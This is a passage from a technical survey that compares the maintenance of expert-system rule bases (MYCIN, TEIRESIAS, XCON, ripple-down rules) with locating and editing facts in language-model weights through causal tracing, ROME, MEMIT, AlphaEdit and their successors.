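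The rules also did not include the reasons for them. One MYCIN rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Without knowing this, someone reading the rule cannot judge whether to make an exception, as a doctor might if the infection could kill the child.

Even terms shared between rules could change meaning. In MYCIN, "significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and evidence that a culture was not contaminated. The program could still give correct answers, but the rules became harder to understand and modify. When Clancey reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what the rules were for.

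### Why R1 could take on new tasks

Nobody had planned for R1 to make a second pass for incomplete orders or to follow customers' special instructions, two of the abilities it gained in 1980. McDermott reports that both required "virtually no change" to its existing rules. Before the second pass, R1 marked the components to leave out. For the special instructions, new rules recognised when an instruction applied and changed working memory to satisfy it, and then the ordinary rules continued as before.

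Several features of R1's task made this possible. Its rules had no certainty factors, because a drive either had a place on a massbus or did not, so there was no running total for a new rule to push over a threshold. The task also divided into loosely connected subtasks done in sequence, and McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask. Most importantly, R1 could place components in an order that never forced it to undo an earlier decision. McDermott had expected to need rules to detect a bad layout and recover from it, but he did not need them.

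However, the grouping also made rules depend on earlier subtasks. To keep conditions short, McDermott didn't have each rule check what those subtasks had done, so changing the result of one could make a later rule go wrong even though none of its conditions mentioned that result. The two additions of 1980 avoided this problem by giving the old rules situations they could already handle. By 1987, about half of XCON's rules were changing every year, and its maintainers could not have made all those changes that way.

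## How do you find the part that needs changing?

McDermott could usually narrow one of R1's mistakes down to a few rules. A wrong diagnosis from MYCIN was harder to trace because it could come from a bad rule, a good rule that failed to fire, or a missing rule. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a medical expert work out which of these had happened, and reproduces a session from December 1975.

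### A session with TEIRESIAS

MYCIN had just listed two bacteria as likely causes of a patient's blood infection, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and named two others that MYCIN should have listed, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. TEIRESIAS had a record of the rules MYCIN had tried, and the session went on as follows:

1. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had produced the wrong answer. The rule gave weak support (0.3) to *Pseudomonas* if the organism had a certain shape, stain and response to oxygen, and its category was unknown.
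2. The expert accepted the rule, but said that MYCIN should have known the category. It was Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have reached this conclusion and marked the condition that had stopped each one. Rule 050, for example, applied only to patients who had caught the infection in hospital.
4. The expert judged that both rules were correct and had been right not to fire, so a rule must be missing.
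5. The expert typed in a new rule. If the patient has a primary infection of the blood, and the culture comes from a part of the body that is normally sterile, the category is Enterobacteriaceae (0.8).
6. TEIRESIAS compared this with similar rules, and pointed out that rules mentioning the infection and the culture site usually mentioned where the organism had entered the body too. The expert agreed to add a condition, and TEIRESIAS filled in "gut" from the patient's record.
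7. The expert typed a reason for the new rule, and TEIRESIAS ran the case again.

All three mistakes disappeared. Now that MYCIN had the category, Rule 184 no longer fired. A different rule, which required the category, fired and added *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

The rule that gave the wrong answer was therefore not the one that needed changing. Deleting Rule 184 would have removed *Pseudomonas* from the list, but it would not have added the two missing bacteria, and MYCIN would have lost a rule that the expert considered correct. The replay narrowed the search to three readable rules and a possible gap, but choosing among them still took medical knowledge.

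TEIRESIAS stored the expert's reason with the rule, along with the author, date and patient. Davis required a reason because MYCIN's experts sometimes came across old rules that seemed to make little sense. A similar record would have helped anyone who found "possibly wrong see ken" in the thyroid file.

### Rule models

The suggestion in step 6 came from a rule model, a statistical summary of the rules that reach a particular kind of conclusion. It recorded which conditions those rules usually contained and which tended to occur together. TEIRESIAS built these models from the rule base without help from the expert. The one it used here summarised six rules.

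A rule model could be built from as few as two rules, so some of its patterns were bound to be coincidences. Davis also warned that the method assumed the existing rules were correct and typical of future ones. If they were not, TEIRESIAS could keep steering the expert towards the same mistake. The expert could always reject its suggestions, and in this session rejected one that the new rule should identify the organism as well as its category.

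The session was also an easy test, because Davis had created the fault by deleting a single rule and, according to the log, wrote the replacement himself. Adding one rule at a time would have helped much less in a new rule base with whole areas missing. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the infectious-disease specialists who worked on MYCIN never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS. The MYCIN team still considered the experiment highly successful and put much of the program into EMYCIN, their general tool for building similar systems.

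### Causal tracing

A developer can save every number that a language model computes on the way to an answer, but the saved numbers do not show which of them mattered. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find out by experiment. They damage the input and see which part of the original computation repairs the answer. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they run the model in three ways:

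- **Clean run.** The model predicts "Seattle", and they save all its hidden vectors.
- **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model will probably give a wrong answer.
- **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer they put back the saved vector. The later layers then run as usual.

They repeat the restored run for each token and layer. The score for each position, called its indirect effect, is

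indirect effect = p(Seattle, with one vector restored) - p(Seattle, corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of it. At this position, feed-forward blocks had a much larger effect than attention (6.6 points against 1.6). Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name. Their editing method, ROME, changes one of these blocks.

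The average pattern seems robust. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models that fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right, and found a similar site at the end of the subject's name in all four.

Results for a single fact are less stable. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for running a causal trace, applying an edit and comparing the model before and after. In GPT-2 XL, the tool traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues chose a few examples by hand, so this does not show how common such shifts are, but it does pose a problem for anyone using a trace to choose one layer to edit.

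The tool can also show that an edited fact behaves differently from the original. Given "Elon Musk was born in", GPT-2 XL first showed a sign of South Africa among its ten leading candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. The model did not seem to be retrieving the new fact the way it had retrieved the old one.

### Is the traced layer the best one to edit?

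Meng and colleagues used the trace averaged across facts to choose a layer for ROME. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the trace for an individual fact shows where to edit that fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at nine layers, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer. If the trace were a good guide, edits would work best at the layers where it was strongest.

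The tracing results did not predict edit success. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was -0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. A developer could do just as well by ignoring the individual traces and always editing the same layer.

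One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the trace to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing procedures and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for the trace to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

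They explained that, because a transformer adds up its layers' outputs, a change at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they wrote. Causal tracing measures which hidden vectors carry a fact, but those may not be the best place to change it. They still saw some use in tracing, since it had drawn attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

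MYCIN's trace was a record of the computation itself. When it showed that Rule 184 had fired, a developer could read the rule's conditions and be certain that making one of them false would stop it. A causal trace of a learned model is an estimate from runs whose input the experimenter has deliberately damaged. It measures the effect of restoring a vector in those runs, but a developer who edits weights wants to know what will happen in normal ones.

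### Finding a decision and changing it

Hase and colleagues studied short factual statements in fairly small models. Later experiments have separated finding from changing in other kinds of behaviour too.

A successful edit is also weak evidence that the behaviour was stored in the edited place. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a model more truthful. They selected 16 of its 1,024 attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) because truthful and untruthful answers produced clearly different activity there. A simple intervention worked much better on these heads than on 16 random ones. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had stood out in the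 original search.

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied a fault that is unusually easy to identify. A model working through a long calculation writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest correctly. In one case this changed the answer from 83 to 323. In five models, the preference for the wrong sign usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. They then subtracted a "minus" direction from the hidden vectors. This corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in calculus problems in Llama-3.3-70B but almost none in Phi-4, although the location was just as clear. The sign was much harder to change in Phi-4 because about 15 layers contributed to it. Even in Llama, the method worked better as a test than as a repair, since it also changed correct minus signs.

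Sometimes the best place to make a change comes before the point where the fault is most visible. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) examined models that get stuck repeating themselves. In one of them, the signal for the repeated word was strongest at layers 13 to 15, but the most effective edit was at layers 10 and 12. The researchers found those layers by trying candidates and letting the model write complete answers. The TEIRESIAS session was similar, in that the wrong answer came from Rule 184 but the repair belonged at an earlier step. TEIRESIAS, however, could follow the chain back from Rule 184 to the missing category.

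Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, come closest to Davis's method, because they use corrections to locate the fault. Their AI agents often asked needless questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam would ask which draft the user meant, even though only one draft was addressed to Sam. Instead of a human supervisor, the researchers used a fixed rule, checked against human judgement, to mark each needless question. They then compared the marked cases with cases where the agent acted without asking, and found a direction in the hidden vectors that controlled whether it asked or acted. Changing it turned 72 to 100% of the needless questions into correct actions across the five models.

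Making the repair permanent was harder. Confining the weight change to the layers they had identified was reliably better than ordinary fine-tuning in only one of the five models. Fine-tuning did better in three, and results for the fifth varied from run to run. They had written down a rule for predicting which models would suit the confined edit, but it failed on a new model, and so did a revised version.

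They also found that in four of the models, the hidden vectors correctly represented the request as clear even when the agent asked a question, so improving the agent's ability to detect ambiguity would have changed a part that already worked. They had begun with a different fault, in which agents repeated questions that the user had already answered. It disappeared when the surrounding software showed the agent its own earlier question, so the weights had not needed fixing.

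### Better ways to locate knowledge

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but think that other methods of locating knowledge can help. In their view, causal tracing favours the parts of a network that turn a fact into an answer over the parts that look the fact up. They edited models' facts about which sports athletes play, fine-tuning only the layers where an athlete's sport first became easy to read from the hidden vectors. These edits held up much better when the test questions were changed to multiple choice. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the old answers, against about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers.

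These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured how probable the new answer became on the edited prompt. Where the edit is made may matter little for producing a new answer and more for making the old one hard to recover. However, the retraining test was informative for only one of Guo and colleagues' tasks. On the others, the models relearned the old answers too easily or hardly at all, whichever parts had been edited.

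Nobody knows exactly where an ordinary model stores a fact, so it is hard to check any method of finding it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the personal details of invented people and allowed that training to change only certain weights, so that they would know where the details were stored. They then checked whether three methods for removing knowledge changed those weights more than others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. A simple method that was given the location of those weights scored 0.915, and fewer of the addresses it deleted came back after further training.

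Knowing the location clearly helped here, but Boglioni and colleagues had deliberately confined facts to chosen weights. Ordinary training does not do this, and they acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localised.

A map of which parts of a model matter for a task can go out of date as the model changes. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly mapped two models while fine-tuning them and found that the important parts shifted, even on a task that a model already did well. Attention components shifted much more than feed-forward ones, which may be why methods based on a fixed map look better for facts than for skills. TEIRESIAS updated the relevant rule models after every change to the rule base, which took very little time. After changing a network's weights, a developer would have to repeat the tracing experiments.

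## Does an edit to a network's weights stay local?

After choosing a layer, a developer must change one answer without changing others. Every prompt passes through the same weights, so the developer cannot simply restrict a change to prompts about Pierre Curie. How far an edit spreads depends on how closely other prompts resemble the edited one inside the network. The best-known weight-editing methods differ mainly in how they limit this spread.

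### A layer as a memory

A feed-forward block contains two matrices of weights. The first, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns a token's hidden vector into a longer list of numbers. Meng and colleagues treat this list as a key, k. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to give a value, v, which the model adds to the hidden vector:

W k = v

The key at the last token of "Pierre Curie" identifies the subject, and the value carries information about him, such as his field. One matrix can hold many key-value pairs because it gives a different value for each key. But the pairs share the same weights, so changing the value for one key usually changes the values for keys that point in similar directions.

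### ROME: one fact in one matrix

ROME changes W in three steps:

1. **Find the key, k\*.** They place the subject's name after 50 short random texts, record the key at the last token of the name each time, and take the average.
2. **Find the new value, v\*.** With the weights fixed, they search for an output that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages outputs that change what the model predicts after "Pierre Curie is a", so that he does not turn into a different kind of thing altogether.
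3. **Change W** so that it returns v\* for k\*, while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys already in the memory, and V a matrix of their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W is the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises the total squared difference between WK and V. Setting the derivative to zero gives

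W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The new matrix, Ŵ, should minimise the same error but must also satisfy Ŵk\* = v\*. The standard way to impose such a condition is to add an unknown vector, Λ (a Lagrange multiplier), which gives

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. With C as shorthand for K Kᵀ, what remains is (Ŵ - W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ, or

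Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* - Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The update is a rank-one matrix, which is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. C, the covariance of the keys, records how often and how strongly keys point in each direction. Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

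The same formula shows what happens to any other key, u. If r stands for the change the edit needs, v\* - Wk\*, then the layer's output for u changes by

r × (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ u) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

Every other key therefore receives some multiple of the same change. The multiple is zero only if u and k\* do not overlap after accounting for C.

Suppose keys have only two numbers. The edit is at k\* = (1, 0), an unrelated fact has the key u = (0.6, 0.8), and C is the identity matrix, which means the sample has no dominant direction. The multiple is then 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so 60% of the change also applies to the unrelated fact. This pushes the output for that fact towards the new fact, though the model may still answer correctly if the old answer remains the most likely one.

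C offers some protection, more for keys that are common in Wikipedia than for rare ones. If the key u appeared nine more times in the sample, C would become I + 9uuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and the leak would fall from 60% to about 9%.

ROME does well on single edits. In tests with 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL, its edits succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts and 96% of rephrasings. The model still preferred the right answer for neighbouring subjects 75% of the time, almost as often as before editing and far more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. Results for GPT-J were similar. Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME and models fine-tuned with a cap on weight changes. They were more likely to find ROME's text consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a loss that did not show up in the automatic scores.

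### MEMIT: many facts in several layers

Meng and colleagues did not intend ROME for large numbers of edits. They developed MEMIT for that purpose in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022).

MEMIT takes a batch of new facts, with keys K₁ and values V₁, and a sample of old knowledge, with keys K₀ and values V₀. It looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ - V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ - V₀‖²

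where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the error on the old ones. The number λ sets how much the old facts count. Since W already gives the right values for the old keys, WK₀ = V₀, and the second term reduces to λ‖ΔK₀‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ - WK₁ holds the changes that the new facts need.

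*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) explains that ROME and MEMIT have the same two goals, but ROME requires the new fact to be stored exactly, while MEMIT balances the two goals against each other. In the two-dimensional example, if λK₀K₀ᵀ is the identity matrix, MEMIT makes 50% of the intended change at the edited key and 30% at the unrelated one. Both changes are half as large as ROME's, so the unrelated key still changes 60% as much as the edited key.

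MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. It first finds the hidden vector that the model should have at the last of these layers. It then changes the layers one by one so that each contributes a roughly equal share of the difference between the current vector and the target. In GPT-J, researchers usually edit six layers.

### AlphaEdit: keeping away from protected keys

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid the compromise between new and old facts. It allows only changes in the null space of K₀, which do not affect the output for the old keys.

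They estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and calculate the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the old keys point that way. They discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and put the rest in a matrix Û. The matrix

P = ÛÛᵀ

removes the protected part of any key and leaves the remainder. If the discarded directions account for the old keys completely, PK₀ = 0, so

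(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

The layer then returns exactly the same values for the old keys, however large Δ is. AlphaEdit no longer needs an error term for old knowledge. It minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ - V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The second term discourages large changes. Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, and the third term discourages the new edit from undoing them. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

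ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that u = (0.6, 0.8) is the only protected key. The change to the weights then has to lie along (0.8, -0.6), the only direction with no overlap with u, and be large enough to produce the full change in output at (1, 0). If we ignore the penalty on large changes, the row that multiplies r is (1, -0.75). The table compares this with ROME's update and adds a third key, (0, 1), which nobody thought to protect.

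| | Plain update | Protected update |
|---|---|---|
| Row that multiplies r | (1, 0) | (1, -0.75) |
| Change at the edited key, (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Change at the unrelated key, (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 0% |
| Change at a third key, (0, 1) | 0% | -75% |
| Size of the weight change | 1 | 1.25 |

Protecting u removes the leak to it but makes the weight change 1.25 times as large as in the plain update. It also disturbs a key that the plain update leaves alone. The closer the protected key is to the edited one, the larger the weight change must be. For a protected key of (0.96, 0.28), it would be about 3.6 times as large as in the plain update.

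It also means that any further edit will disturb something on the protected list. To preserve both u and the first edit, a change must have no effect on either key, and in two dimensions only a change of zero satisfies this.

Real keys are much longer (14,336 numbers in LLaMA3-8B), but a sample of 100,000 facts can still use up every direction. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no eigenvalues of exactly zero, so there is no true null space. AlphaEdit gets its free directions by treating small eigenvalues as zero. Each edit therefore changes the old values slightly, and these errors add up. Over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit often disturbed the old values more than MEMIT did.

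### ROME and MEMIT after repeated edits

Meng and colleagues tested each ROME edit separately. A maintainer would keep correcting the same model, as Digital did with XCON. The results for sequential editing are very different.

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) compares several editors with INLAY, which stores corrections outside the weights. On 147 single edits to GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT each got 84% of answers correct. When Singh applied ROME edits one after another to GPT-2 XL, retention of earlier edits and locality had both fallen to zero by the 25th edit. ROME also collapsed on GPT-J. MEMIT kept perfect scores on GPT-J at every recorded checkpoint, though Singh does not say how many edits had been made by then. Singh first described this damage as a general weakness of weight editing, but narrowed the claim to ROME because of MEMIT's results.

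MEMIT can make more edits than ROME before the model degrades badly, but it also has a limit. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, one at a time. A single MEMIT edit was less likely than a ROME edit to ruin the model, but fewer of the edits succeeded, and accuracy on neighbouring facts declined steadily.

### AlphaEdit up to 3,000 edits and beyond

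AlphaEdit was a clear improvement at the scale Fang and colleagues designed it for. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Generality | Right answer preferred for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 66% | 65% | 52% |
| LLaMA3-8B | AlphaEdit | 99% | 94% | 68% |
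| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 100% | 94% | 66% |

Before editing, LLaMA3-8B preferred the right answer for neighbouring subjects 89% of the time, so AlphaEdit's edits were not completely local. But on six tests of general language ability, the model did as well after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits as before, while its scores were close to zero after 2,000 edits with the other methods.

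*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,000 edits and got almost the same scores on all three models. AlphaEdit also worked on the newer Qwen2.5-3B, where edit success was 99.8% and the score for neighbours fell only from 84% to 80%. It failed on Gemma-2, perhaps because that model rescales the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the hidden vector, which the method does not account for. It also failed on Phi-3, but that result is hard to interpret because Phi-3 scored near random on the test even before editing.

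When Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits, the results became erratic.

| Model | Edit success after 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97% | 48% | 48% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 49% | 69% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 49% | 48% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 48% | 98% |

A score near 50% is very bad on this test, because a model choosing at random between the old and new answers would get about half right. After 5,000 edits, the scores for rephrasings and neighbouring subjects were close to 50% too.

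GPT-J's apparent recovery is suspicious because further edits are unlikely to repair a ruined model, and because its scores on general language tests did not collapse at 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or comes from a fault in the evaluation. The evidence that LLaMA3-8B declined is stronger. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and it also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

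After 2,000 edits, the edited models wrote incoherent text, even though their edit scores were still excellent. A fault in the software that generated the text was part of the cause, but fixing it did not solve the problem, and the researchers could not tell whether the rest came from the software or the edits. Ren and colleagues also got lower scores when they let edited models write full answers. After a series of AlphaEdit edits, a version of Llama-8B trained for step-by-step reasoning gave the new answer on 46% of edited prompts, compared with 1% for ROME. AlphaEdit also preserved the model's ability to solve mathematics problems through 100 edits, by which point ROME had almost destroyed it.

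### Making 10,000 edits one at a time

Batches make the task easier because 10,000 edits in batches of 200 change the weights only 50 times. In the BetaEdit experiments, Liu and colleagues instead made each edit separately and required the new answer to be the model's most likely output. They also gave MEMIT the extra term that protects earlier edits. The table shows edit success on the false statements compiled by Meng and colleagues.

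| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 99% | 87% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | AlphaEdit | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | BetaEdit | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | MEMIT | 97% | 85% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | AlphaEdit | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | BetaEdit | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98% | 75% | 27% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99% | 96% | 83% |
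| GPT-J | BetaEdit | 99% | 97% | 86% |

BetaEdit makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It restores the penalty for disturbing old knowledge, since the projection doesn't protect that knowledge completely. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set, recalculating the projection P every 1,000 edits because doing so after each edit would be too slow. LLaMA3-8B needed both changes to keep working through even 5,000 edits.

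Protecting earlier edits also helps preserve the rest of the model. Liu and colleagues proved that this protection reduces the total weight change if successive edits do not move the weights in opposing directions. Without it, edits with overlapping keys repeatedly move the weights in the same direction.

BetaEdit's edits were still not local. After 10,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B gave the right answer as its first choice for 10% of the facts about subjects similar to the edited ones, down from 22%. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 14% to 4%. Both models still scored close to 60% on MMLU, so this general exam did not show how much accuracy they had lost on those facts.

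Later in 2026, the same group, with several new members, proposed another solution in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They again found that AlphaEdit collapsed on LLaMA3-8B within 10,000 single edits, while it kept a success rate of 84% on GPT-J. They argue that existing methods ignore two facts about how keys are distributed.

A small number of directions account for much of the variation among keys. The editing method GEDIT forbids any change along the strongest directions, which together cover about 85% of the variation, and only discourages changes along the others. Adding this to AlphaEdit raised its success rate on LLaMA3-8B after 10,000 edits from zero to 78%. The GEDIT paper also reports that a method could disturb old values more in total and still have better locality, provided it left the strongest directions alone.

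The second is that some edits are harder to make than others. In a method like MEMIT, a single edit achieves a fraction e/(1 + e) of the intended change, where

e = k\*ᵀ (λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹ k\*

If the old keys rarely point the same way as k\*, e is large and the edit goes through almost completely. If they often do, e is small and most of the edit is lost. When Liu and colleagues used the same λ for 10,000 edits, those with a low e tended to fail but did little damage, while those with a high e usually succeeded but did more. GEDIT therefore adjusts λ for each edit. Adding this adjustment to AlphaEdit, without the protection for the strongest directions, delayed its collapse on LLaMA3-8B from 2,000 edits to 5,000.

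### Edits that share a subject or a word

All these results come from favourable lists of edits. The false statements compiled by Meng and colleagues cover 20,391 subjects in 21,919 records, so few edits concern the same person or place. A maintainer's list would probably include more edits about the same subject, such as three corrections for a company that changes its chief executive, headquarters and name in the same year.

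In ROME and its successors, the key comes from the subject's name, so three corrections about one company have almost the same key. A second edit that changes the value for that key may undo the first, but protecting the first edit also makes the second harder to apply. In the two-dimensional example, this would be like protecting (1, 0) and then trying to edit (1, 0) again.

The BetaEdit experiments show how serious this kind of overlap can be. Liu and colleagues attached each edit to the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject. Prompts about different subjects often end with the same word, such as "is", so their keys became much more alike. With protection for earlier edits, the success rate on LLaMA3-8B was 55% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000, compared with 97% and 96% when they used the subject. They did not test many edits to the same subject, but they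 say their method would struggle with this.

### Why a small edit can have large effects

The equations so far describe the output of one layer, which later layers process. Ren and colleagues argue that a change in that output can be small overall but very large relative to the signals some later layers use.

They measured how much hidden vectors vary along different directions. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction had a singular value (a measure of this variation) of 303, and the weakest had a value of about 0.0000076, which is 40 million times smaller. They compare an edit's effect along each direction with the usual size of the signal there:

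R = |c| / (σ / √n)

Here c is the change along the direction, σ is that direction's singular value, and n is the number of hidden vectors in the sample. A change of the same absolute size would give an R 40 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest. Even a single edit often gave an R above 1 in many directions, meaning the change exceeded the normal signal. If successive edits push the same way, R grows in proportion to the number of edits. In practice, the weak directions also shift as edits accumulate.

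AlphaEdit's projection does not prevent this. It restricts which keys trigger a change, but the change to the layer's output still points along r, so it includes any weak directions that r contains.

This account explains how damage could spread, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a large R does not prove that the model will behave worse, since the model may not use a weak direction. For MEMIT and ROME, edit success fell as R rose, with correlations of -0.96 and -0.86. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because R and the damage both tend to increase with the number of edits, whether or not one causes the other. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was only -0.20 and could easily have been chance. Ren and colleagues describe their theory as a hypothesis that further experiments could disprove.

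### What protecting a key guarantees

An exact null space guarantees mathematically that the one matrix being edited will return the same value as before for every key on the list. The guarantee also covers any combination of listed keys, which may be why a sample of Wikipedia facts helps to preserve abilities that nobody listed.

However, a prompt produces a key at every token, so the guarantee covers an answer only if it covers all the keys that contribute to it. It does not cover keys that are neither on the list nor combinations of listed keys, and the example shows that these can end up worse off. It also preserves mistakes, so AlphaEdit cannot correct a fact whose key lies entirely within the protected directions. In real models, the null space is only approximate, so each edit is expected to do little harm to the listed keys rather than guaranteed to do none, and the experiments show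 that this harm adds up.

### Rules and vectors compared

Rules can also affect one another indirectly through a named conclusion, as the infection and treatment rules did in the earlier example. A maintainer could find the connection by searching the rule base for every rule that mentioned the infection, even if judging the connection's effect took medical knowledge.

Two edits to a network interact because their keys overlap, so a maintainer cannot find the interaction by searching for a shared term. Almost any two keys overlap a little, whereas in R1 a rule about massbuses had no bearing on a rule whose conditions could never hold during the same subtask. Overlap too small to matter after one edit may matter after thousands.

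With ROME's equation, a developer can calculate exactly how much an edit will change a layer's output for any other key before changing the weights, an advantage MYCIN's maintainers didn't have. The developer could use this to screen a proposed edit against a list of important facts. But the equation covers only one layer, so the developer would still have to run the edited model to see whether its answers had changed.

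Repairing a side effect also affects the two kinds of system differently. A knowledge engineer who found that a rule fired for the wrong patients could add a condition to it, which made the rule longer and harder to read but left just as much room for other rules. A developer who finds that an edit has damaged another fact can protect that fact's key and redo the edit, but each independent key protected leaves one fewer direction for later edits.

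## Can a correction be confined to the cases that need it?

Adding a condition to a rule can affect every case the rule covers, just as changing a shared weight in a neural network can affect every prompt. A maintainer can avoid both problems by leaving the faulty part alone and storing the correction beside it as an exception. The people who had struggled to maintain GARVAN-ES1 developed ripple-down rules to do this, attaching each correction to the rule that gave the wrong answer. External edits to neural networks work in much the same way. The exception must still apply to the cases that need it and no others, and the methods for determining when it applies are very different in rule bases and networks.

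### How ripple-down rules work

In the simplest version, each rule has conditions, a conclusion and up to two links to other rules. If the conditions hold, the program follows the "if-true" link, and otherwise the "if-false" link. It stops when there is no link to follow, and the last rule whose conditions held gives the answer. The top rule has no conditions, so every case gets an answer. In the thyroid system that Gaines and Compton describe, the default answer is "no thyroid disorder".

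When an expert rejects an answer, the correction goes as follows:

1. The expert states the right answer.
2. The program finds the end of the path that the case followed, where it will attach a new rule.
3. It displays the differences between the new case and the cornerstone case of the rule that gave the wrong answer. A cornerstone case is the stored case that prompted a rule.
4. The expert chooses one or more of these differences, which become the new rule's conditions.
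5. The program stores the new case as the cornerstone of the new rule.

The old rule stays as it was. Gaines and Compton illustrate this with some real thyroid rules, three of which form a chain:

- Rule 2.32: if T3 and FTI (two measures of thyroid hormone) are both low, give diagnosis 32.
- Rule 25.11, an exception to 2.32: if TSH is high, give diagnosis 11.
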